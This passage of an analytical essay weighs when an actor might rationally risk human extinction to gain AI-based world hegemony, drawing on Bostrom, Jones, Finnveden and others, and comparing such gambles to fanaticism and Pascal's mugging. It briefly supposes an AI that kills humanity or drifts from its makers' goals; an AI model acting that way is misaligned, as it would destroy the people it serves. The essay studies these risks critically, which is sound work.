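Some people argue that the prize is vast because it includes the resources of space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and could support 10²³ people, even if they had biological bodies. Whoever controlled humanity's expansion might control all of these resources.

If humanity survives without a hegemon, it can reach space too. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, that a hegemon would get everything, and that the actor would otherwise get a share s. Then R = 1/s. Aarne and Petrie got their range this way, from 2 for a half share to 10 for a tenth. The size of the universe cancels out. A vast future makes winning worth more, but it also makes extinction a greater loss, because the actor loses the share it would otherwise have had.

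Under the formula, the strongest states have the least reason to gamble. A country that expects to get 60% of space has an R of 1.67 and a critical risk of 40%, while one that expects 2% has an R of 50 and a critical risk of 98%. Both R and the critical risk would be lower if each extra galaxy added less value than the last.

To get a much larger ratio, the gambler has to claim that only a hegemon would ever leave Earth. Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. If a shared world stayed on Earth for good, a hegemon that captured the rest of that energy could have about a billion times as much. But it's hard to see why a shared world would stay. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could launch small spacecraft toward every star system in the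 Milky Way, and toward other galaxies. A technically advanced shared world would have a very long time to try.

A rival might instead keep the actor out of space. In a conversation that Forethought published, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States, with perhaps 99% of the world's launch capacity, could lock other countries out. If it succeeded, the outcome for those countries would be closer to subordination than to shared survival. Fear of this gives them a reason to race only if the United States would try to lock them out whether or not they raced.

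An actor that cares about humanity as a whole would also count the resources that other people get. On that view, a shared future already contains nearly all the value, and hegemony is better only if the hegemon would use the resources better. If the actor thinks it would use them 20% better, then h = 1.2 and the critical risk is 17%.

Oddly, taking an even wider view can make this actor more reckless. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another intelligent species would probably evolve, and that aliens might eventually settle our region if none did. If such civilisations would be as good as ours, he says, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. Extinction would then be worth 0.75 instead of 0, which gives

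R = (1.2 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 1.8

and raises the critical risk to 44%. But this doesn't carry over easily to extinction caused by AI, since MacAskill also expects that an AI that killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. The actor would need to believe that this civilisation was worth having as well.

### Why a permanent prize rewards patience

Suppose hegemony would bring one unit of value a year for a million years, an attempt today has a 50% risk of extinction, and twenty years of safety research would cut that risk to 40%. Attempting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 units, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 999,980 = 599,988. The delay gains 100,000 units from greater safety and loses 12 from the shorter period of rule, without counting any value in the twenty ordinary years. Even if the research lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point,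 the gain from waiting would roughly equal the loss.

Bostrom makes this argument for humanity as a whole. Every second of delay in settling our supercluster loses the potential for at least ten trillion human lives. Even so, he concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and ten million years is only 1% of a billion. Anyone who calls the prize vast because it is permanent therefore has a strong reason to pursue it slowly.

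The argument works only if waiting lowers the risk. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as research tools, so slowing AI also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advanced systems help, but answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next replaces it. This is a good answer to supporters of racing, but it doesn't show that a complete halt would lower the risk by much.

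A state also has more reason to wait than an elderly leader does. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of dying each year and values the prize only if he lives to receive it. He has a 36% chance of surviving a twenty-year delay. If the delay raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, his own chance of receiving the prize still falls from 50% to 0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 22%. Even if all the safety gains came early, he would wait at most about three and a half years for them.

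Bostrom recognised in his 2003 paper that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On this view, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. In an online version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that the analysis leaves out the long-term view, on which reducing existential risk matters most. The two papers are consistent because they concern the interests of different groups of people. But an actor can't justify a high risk by the million-year prize and also justify hurrying by its own short life, unless it expects to live long enough to enjoy the prize.

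The strongest objection to waiting is that a rival may gain permanent hegemony first. This fear drives the preemptive races that Roussel and colleagues model. In the example, if losing to the rival is as bad as extinction, waiting is better only if the chance of losing during the twenty years is below one in six, or about 0.9% a year. If life under the rival is worth 30% as much as the prize, and the rival's attempt also has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the twenty-year limit rises to about 22%.

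So even a modest chance of being overtaken can cancel a ten-point gain in safety. That chance depends on the rival's plans. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An agreement that made both sides wait would remove the objection.

### Could AI-based hegemony last?

No government has come close to lasting a million years, but past governments depended on people. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove the usual causes of collapse. Regimes have fallen to foreign invaders, to quarrels over the succession, to new technologies that favoured other groups, and to revolts by their own soldiers. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI officials would not age, and AI soldiers loyal to the regime would not join a coup. The regime could also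 use AI to watch anyone who might threaten it.

The regime would still have to keep its goals from changing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing copies of the original AI in many places and using error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. The regime could then restart an unaltered copy from time to time and ask it whether later systems still followed the original goals. For important decisions, it could take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different experiences.

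They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth if it was willing to give up growth and technological progress. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it met powerful aliens.

These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely, and they assume a regime that already dominates the world and can align its AI. The paper expresses less confidence that the regime could prevent every gradual change in an AI's goals. This matters for the gamble because p covers only the attempt. An AI that obeyed its makers while they took over could still change its goals centuries later, which would raise the yearly chance that hegemony ends.

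Longer lives for rulers would probably not be enough either. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing.

But a regime doesn't need all of this technology on its first day. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. The yearly chance of collapse then keeps shrinking. If a regime has a 10% chance of collapsing in the first period, and that chance halves each period, its chance of never collapsing is about 81%. With a constant yearly risk, however small, it would be certain to collapse eventually.

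Even if something lasts, it might not be what the leader wanted. MacAskill is more concerned with values that persist than with particular rulers or regimes. An AI enforcing a constitution might preserve its founders' principles for a million years without keeping their chosen successors in power, so a leader who wants personal rule can't count all of that time as part of his prize.

### Would the advantage be decisive in the first place?

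James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the most detailed reasons for doubting that any state could disarm a nuclear rival. A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival could make the task harder with decoys. Even if the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities.

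Fearon also doubts that economic strength would bring control. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country could use AI to become many times richer than its nuclear-armed rivals and still be unable to rule them.

This is a strong argument against a quick victory but a weaker one against a slow victory, because the rival's countermeasures would have to keep working for as long as the leader kept improving its AI. Fearon also accepts that an AI capable of controlling the minds of an enemy's leaders would change his conclusion, although he thinks this is unlikely.

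Davidson describes a slower route that needs no attack. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output further. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets larger, so a country or trading bloc with more than half of the world's output could grow faster than the rest of the world until it produced over 99%. The United States now produces about a quarter. Davidson calculates that its share might reach about 70% if it grew by the same factor as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution.

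Copying is the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Other countries can buy a new robot and take it apart, or train their own systems on the answers of a leading AI. Davidson thinks the leader could probably outgrow everyone else only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying, which would hurt its own trade somewhat. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they could not keep up with a country whose progress had become a hundred times faster.

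That reply works better for factories than for software. A spy who steals a finished AI model gets years of progress at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would stop the best-resourced states. They also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A country with the most advanced AI might easily defeat one that had only today's systems, yet have no decisive advantage over one whose systems were slightly less advanced. A rival that feared falling too far behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

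A very fast burst of AI progress might create a large enough lead before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no human government would have the advantage. They say that none of these points is conclusive, and recommend only a modestly lower estimate of the expected benefits of racing.

If a country got far ahead, resources in space could make its lead last. Davidson points out that the leader's technology would eventually stop improving, and other countries would then catch up. But a country that had claimed most of the solar system's resources by then would keep its advantage.

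### When permanence is only probable

Let c be the probability that a successful attempt brings hegemony that is both decisive and lasting. Suppose that otherwise the advantage soon fades and leaves a world worth about as much as shared survival. If lasting hegemony is worth h*, then

h = c × h* + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 + c(h* − 1).

| Chance of lasting hegemony (c) | h if h* = 4 | Critical risk | h if h* = 40 | Critical risk |
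|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 75% | 40 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 60% | 20.5 | 95% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 23% | 4.9 | 80% |
| 1% | 1.03 | 3% | 1.39 | 28% |

Doubts like Fearon's have a large effect on an actor with h* = 4. If it thinks hegemony has a 10% chance of lasting, instead of being certain to last, the highest extinction risk it would accept falls from 75% to 23%. The same doubts have little effect on an actor with h* = 40, which would still accept an 80% risk. With a large enough h*, even a tiny chance of permanence would justify the gamble.

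The table also overstates the attempt's value, because a failed bid for dominance might leave the world worse off than before. Suppose failure led to a long war or a hostile alliance against the actor, and the resulting world was worth only 0.5. With h* = 4 and a 10% chance of lasting hegemony, the attempt would be worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85 even if the AI were certain to be safe, so the actor would do better to hold back.

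## Is there a limit to the risk that any prize can justify?

If h can be as large as we like, then a big enough prize can justify any extinction risk short of certainty. But utility may have a ceiling. Suppose no outcome, however good, can have a utility above B, on the scale where extinction is 0 and shared survival is 1. Then h is at most B, and the highest risk that any prize can justify is

p_max = 1 − 1/B.

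An actor with B = 1.1 refuses any extinction risk above 9%, even for permanent control of the whole universe. The risk limit rises to 50% with B = 2 and 99% with B = 100. A ceiling therefore makes an actor cautious only if it is close to the value the actor places on shared survival.

A low ceiling also makes doubts about permanence matter more. If hegemony has only a 10% chance of lasting, an actor with B = 2 has an h of at most 1 + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 1.1, and the cap falls from 50% to 9%. Without a ceiling, a bigger prize could make up for the doubt.

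The limit on acceptable risk applies only if holding back is safe. If a rival will race regardless and a second racer adds no danger, an actor that prefers its own hegemony to the rival's will race at any risk, even if its limit is very low.

### Growth against extinction

Economists can estimate this limit, at least when the prize is consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, there is no rival, everyone shares the gains, and a planner decides how long to run an AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. The model assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever, and that death has a utility of zero.

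The planner needs to know how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. Jones starts from a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about six.

Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing a life worth v times consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as 1% × v is less than 10%, so the planner stops when v reaches 10. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then matters less to them compared with staying alive.

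How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ = 3, a quarter as much.

With log utility, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2%.

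The log-utility planner chooses a one-in-three risk, but it would tolerate a higher one. If a single gamble offered 55 times today's consumption, success would raise the planner's utility from 6 to 10, so it would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10 = 40%.

The result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones acknowledges that both risk figures are made up.

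### How low is the ceiling?

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. When γ is above 1, the utility function in Jones's model is

u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ − 1).

As c grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. At today's consumption, c = 1 and utility equals v, which means that ū = v + 1/(γ − 1). Dividing this ceiling by today's utility gives

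B = 1 + 1/[v(γ − 1)],

and putting that into 1 − 1/B gives the general cap:

p_max = 1/[1 + v(γ − 1)].

With v = 6, the cap is 1/7, or 14%, for γ = 2 and 1/13, or 8%, for γ = 3. Log utility, u(c) = v + ln c, has no ceiling. The table shows the highest risk each kind of actor would accept for a given increase in consumption.

| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
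| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

An actor with γ = 2 gets half of the possible benefit from the first doubling of its consumption, and hardly cares whether consumption rises 10-fold or 1,000-fold. An actor with log utility always wants more, but its critical risk rises slowly as consumption grows. It would need about 3 × 10²³ times today's consumption to accept a 90% risk.

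For an actor with log utility, the universe may be too small to justify an extinction risk much above 90%. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars within humanity's reach. If all 10²⁰ were like the Sun, they would give off about 2 × 10²⁹ times the energy that reaches Earth. If consumption rose in proportion, the actor would accept a risk of about 92%. A 99% risk would require 10²⁵⁸ times today's consumption.

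Jones's limits are lower than the general cap because a fuller version of the model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. That growth brings shared survival closer to the ceiling on utility. Even an AI that immediately brought infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1% with γ = 2 and 2.6% with γ = 3.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth to the simpler model. In one case, this cuts the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also finds that a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% does more harm than good in most cases, because it delays the growth.

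The caps depend on the values chosen for v and γ. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000. If a year of life is still worth $250,000, v falls to about 4.5, and the cap rises to 18% for γ = 2 and 10% for γ = 3. The choice of γ matters even more. With v = 6, the cap is 25% if γ = 1.5 and 63% if γ = 1.1.

Jones prefers values of γ above 1 partly because lower values would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. It is reasonable to reject a utility function because it justifies terrible choices, but the model then can't be independent evidence that those choices are terrible. Another weakness is that figures like the $10 million one come mostly from how people deal with small risks, such as a slightly more dangerous job, but the model applies them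 to a one-in-seven chance that everyone dies.

The function also gives the wrong result for poor people. With γ = 2, it assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly consider their lives worth living.

Among people above that level, the model implies that the rich should be much more cautious than the poor. Someone who consumes a fifth of the average would accept a risk of up to 71% for unlimited consumption, while someone who consumes ten times the average would accept at most 1.4%. Presidents and the heads of AI companies consume about ten times the average or far more, so if they wanted only consumption, they would refuse almost any chance of extinction.

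### Does power behave like consumption?

Bostrom and colleagues think that typical people have diminishing returns to power. They say most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options give power over one life on average, so people who prefer the first have diminishing returns to power.

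An actor like this prefers a sure share of the world to a gamble for all of it. Suppose a government would find half of the world's power 95% as satisfying as all of it. Then h = 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05, and the government will accept at most a 5% risk of extinction. If half the power were half as satisfying, it would accept a risk of up to 50%.

Abundance strengthens the case for sharing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Superintelligence could make comfort, health and many private projects cheap enough that nobody would need to control the world to have them. If a shared world could eventually build safe superintelligence, actors with these aims would have little to gain from hegemony.

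But some goals, such as high rank, can't be met by making everyone richer. A leader who wants to be above all others gains nothing from growth that raises everybody equally. Rank has a ceiling, since nobody can be higher than first, but the leader may value being first far more than shared survival. If being one of several equals is worth a tenth as much as supremacy, then h = 10 and the leader will accept up to a 90% risk of extinction.

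Ideology can work the same way. Someone who wants all of humanity to live under one faith or political system may value the last billion converts as much as the first, or even more if a single independent state would count as failure. Anyone who enjoys domination for its own sake needs other people to be subordinate, which a shared world can't offer however rich it is.

Typical people don't usually run great powers, so the intuition about them, though convincing, may not apply to those who do. Someone whose desire for power was easy to satisfy would be less likely to spend decades competing for more of it. Bostrom and colleagues expect that some actors will bet heavily on risky technology, and that a lucky winner could overtake even the richest and most cautious actors.

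History suggests that some rulers are hard to satisfy, but we can't infer their γ from it. Napoleon already dominated most of continental Europe when he invaded Russia in 1812, but he presumably expected to win, so he may have underestimated the risk rather than knowingly accepted a large one. Economists estimate γ from choices about money, and nobody has measured it for world domination. The caps of 8% and 14% are therefore a poor guide to the risk an ambitious leader might accept for hegemony, though they are reasonable for a comfortable citizen seeking greater wealth.

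### A longer life as the prize

Even for a citizen, Jones's model caps the utility of each year but not the number of years. Jones considers an AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What the AI brings | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
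| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate matters far more than raising growth from 10% to infinity. The model discounts future years by 2% a year, which is the 1% death rate plus a further 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, so a life is worth 1/0.015 = 67 discounted years instead of 1/0.02 = 50. That gives a payoff ratio of 1.33 and an acceptable risk of 25%, even if no one gets richer.

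If the planner barely discounts the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90% for an AI that halves the death rate. Without that benefit, it falls to 3.1% for γ = 2 and 0.9% for γ = 3, because the future that extinction would destroy is worth more while the bounded gain stays the same. The 90% result is partly due to population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. But in a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life still justifies a 50% risk.

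These results treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason for disagreeing, which is that having children can partly or fully make up for a person's own mortality but offers no protection against extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants should therefore demand more than one year of extra life for each year they might lose to extinction.

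A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* doubts that wealth would have diminishing returns for digital people who could rapidly copy themselves. Such people could spend their wealth on more lives instead of more comfort, which would also get around the yearly ceiling. The commenter also objects that Jones's model makes risky options look too good because it leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy.

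### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom takes the argument from longevity much further in the 2026 paper that compares superintelligence to risky surgery. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would permanently lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The payoff ratio is 1,400/40 = 35, so launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%.

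The threshold is much lower if the medical gains are modest. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, people should accept a risk of up to 33%, or up to 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 discounted years and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

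People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this, he uses a risk aversion of 0.26, a typical value from studies of health choices. People's desire for more life seems to fade much more slowly than their desire for more money. In the simple comparison, the payoff ratio then falls from 35 to 35^0.74, or about 14, and the threshold drops only to 93%.

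Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete after about seventy years and that centuries more would therefore add little. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but it can't show that anyone would value their thousandth year as much.

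Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk if waiting would make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, people now alive do best by waiting 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19%. If it starts at 99%, they do best by waiting 15.9 years, until it falls to the same level. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system.

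The preferences Jones assumes can also justify caution. The 2025 paper's baseline is a 1% extinction risk over ten years, half of which spending could eliminate. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its income on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. He warned that selfish actors should accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

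Bostrom's paper drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and he fears that politicians will take such reasoning literally as a guide to policy. Commenters on the online version pointed out that people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that counting only their own years of life leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for elderly parents favors speeding up AI. He also said that he sees the paper's viewpoint as one part of a more plausible view, not as the whole truth.

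Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a tiny chance of immortality. We are glad they did not, so this is a strong objection to using the paper as a guide for humanity. The objection is weaker for a selfish leader, who may not care whether later generations exist.

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Most people would consider it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, but by this measure it would be a slight improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years per person to 42 (3% of 1,400).

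The prize in Bostrom's argument is longevity, and nobody has to dominate the world to get it. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence only as separate motives some people might have for hurrying. A leader who wants to live for centuries could get the same medicine from a joint project or even from a generous rival.

The argument is a much weaker reason to attempt hegemony if a careful joint project would safely provide the same medicine ten years later. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 78% chance of surviving the wait, so holding back gives them about 1,100 years of life on average. The payoff ratio falls from 35 to 1.27, and the critical risk falls from 97% to 21%. For an elderly leader with a life expectancy of ten years, holding back gives only about 520 years, and the critical risk is 63%.

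## Is this fanaticism or Pascal's mugging?

Someone who accepts a 90% risk of extinction for a large enough prize looks like a fanatic or the victim of a con. Philosophers have defined both charges precisely. Whether either applies depends mostly on how small the chance of success is and why the actor believes the prize is so large.

### What fanaticism means

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 to give away. The donor could give it to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to speculative research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the chance of this is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value, and it still would if the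 $2,000 could otherwise save a billion people.

The general principle behind that verdict is fanaticism, which doesn't need infinite values. Fanaticism is the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

The hegemony gamble without a rival has this form. Shared survival is v, hegemony is V, extinction is 0, and ε is 1 − p, the chance that humanity survives the attempt. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility has no upper bound is a fanatic in this sense, because for any extinction risk short of certainty, a large enough prize would justify taking it.

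Taking one gamble doesn't make an actor a fanatic, because fanaticism is a claim about every probability and every size of prize. A ceiling on utility rules out strict fanaticism, but a very high ceiling can still produce choices that look fanatical, as Petra Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value*.

### The wager and the mugger

The best-known argument from a small chance of a huge reward is Pascal's wager, by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so belief has a higher expected utility than disbelief, however unlikely God's existence is.

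Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* discusses the problems with assigning infinite utility to salvation in Pascal's wager. One is that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God also has infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is still infinity. An actor that assigned infinite utility to hegemony would have the same problem. It would value an attempt with a 99% extinction risk as much as one with a 1% risk, so it would have no reason to do safety research.

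Another objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who sends only atheists to heaven, and their infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, accepted this answer to the wager but described a finite version to which it did not seem to apply. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this arrow notation, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes.

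The number is vast but takes only a few symbols to write, and a standard way of assigning probabilities gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. Adding an arrow to the number makes the stranger's story only slightly more complicated, so its probability falls a little while the number of victims grows enormously. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else it cared about. He thought the stranger should get nothing, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

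In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Eventually he claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The offer is therefore worth 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ = 100 happy days on average, and he hands over the wallet.

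### How the hegemony gamble compares

Keeping the wallet in Pascal's mugging corresponds to shared survival in the hegemony gamble, and losing it for nothing corresponds to extinction.

| | Bostrom's mugging | Hegemony, p = 50% | Hegemony, p = 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million |
| R must exceed | 10 quadrillion | 2 | 1 million |
| Evidence for the prize | The mugger's word | Disputed arguments about AI, weapons and growth | The same, plus a guess that R is above a million |
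| Who gains if people believe in it | The mugger | Some AI companies and officials | The same |

At p = 50%, an actor with R slightly above 2 has an even chance of getting what it wants, and it values the prize only about twice as much as what it already has. The stakes are terrible, and we can call the gamble reckless or wicked, but it isn't fanaticism or a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. By the same reasoning, wanting to stop AI development because of a 10% extinction risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging either.

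The argument does become fanatical as p approaches 100%. At a 99.9999% risk, the actor gives up a safe world for a one-in-a-million chance of success, and only the size of the imagined prize makes this look worthwhile. A 10% chance is poor but not tiny, and nearly everyone would call a one-in-a-million chance tiny, but there is no sharp boundary between the two.

The evidence is also better than the mugger's. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares a mugger who promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for some pocket change, the warlord will release the medicine if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would ignore the mugger but pay the warlord, even if both offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our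 understanding of how the world works, while the magic is possible only if that understanding is badly wrong.

A lasting AI-based hegemony is closer to the snow example. James Fearon doubts that any state could disarm a nuclear rival, but his argument rests on submarines, decoys and smuggled bombs, which other analysts can dispute without rejecting known physics. There is much less evidence for the claim that hegemony would be a million times as good as shared survival, because no observation could confirm that figure in the way that spying might reveal how advanced a rival's AI is.

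Self-interest is a more serious worry. A company that wants public money or lighter regulation gains if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, and so does an official whose budget depends on the race. Unlike Pascal, the government can ignore what these people say and still have evidence from independent researchers. If its estimate of the prize falls sharply when it excludes everyone who benefits from a high estimate, the comparison with the mugger becomes much fairer.

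The gamble also risks far more than the wallet Pascal loses if the mugger is lying, because the actor kills everyone if its attempt goes wrong. Someone who thinks Pascal was foolish to pay should therefore be even more reluctant to gamble humanity on an equally doubtful promise.

### When the whole case rests on a tiny possibility

An argument can look ordinary and still depend on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Suppose an attempt has a 90% extinction risk, so h must exceed 10. The actor is 99.9% sure that h = 3, but it gives a 0.1% credence to some theory on which h = 1,000,000. Its expected h is

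0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,003.

The attempt is then worth about 0.1 × 1,003 = 100, compared with 1 for holding back. The extra value comes from the case where humanity survives and the strange theory is true, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. An adviser could leave out that probability and report only that the attempt has a 10% chance of success and is worth a hundred times as much as restraint, which would not sound fanatical.

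We can test how much this possibility matters by removing it and recalculating. With h = 3 for certain, the attempt is worth only 0.3 and the actor should hold back, so the case for the attempt depended entirely on a one-in-10,000 chance. If the extinction risk were 50% instead, the attempt would be worth 1.5 without the strange theory, and the actor would still go ahead. Including the theory would then greatly increase the expected utility without changing the decision.

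A credence much smaller than 0.1% can still be decisive. If the extinction risk is 90%, a credence of seven in a million that h = 1,000,000 is enough to raise the expected h from 3 to the required 10. Few people could honestly claim a lower credence than that in a strange theory, so almost anyone could end up endorsing the attempt.

Sensible precautions also fail the test, so a flipped verdict doesn't prove that the choice is irrational. Nobody would wear a seat belt if we removed the small chance of a crash. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a forum post, gives the example of asteroid defence, where researchers have spent decades getting better at detecting dangerous asteroids and have tested ways to deflect them. An asteroid impact is unlikely in any given year, but there is plenty of evidence about how often impacts happen and what they do. The test shows which possibility needs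 evidence. If the only support for h = 1,000,000 is that nobody can rule it out, the actor has little more evidence than Pascal had.

The test also has a loophole. Someone could divide the 0.1% into a thousand slightly different theories, each with a credence of one in a million, so that removing any one of them leaves the verdict unchanged. To prevent this, we should remove all the extreme theories together, for example by leaving out the best outcomes until their combined probability reaches a chosen limit, such as one in a thousand. The limit is partly arbitrary, so several are worth trying.

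### The same possibility may apply to shared survival

So far the strange theory has raised only the value of hegemony, leaving shared survival at 1. But if the theory is that the *future* might be vast, it could also make shared survival worth far more, as permanence and the resources of space did.

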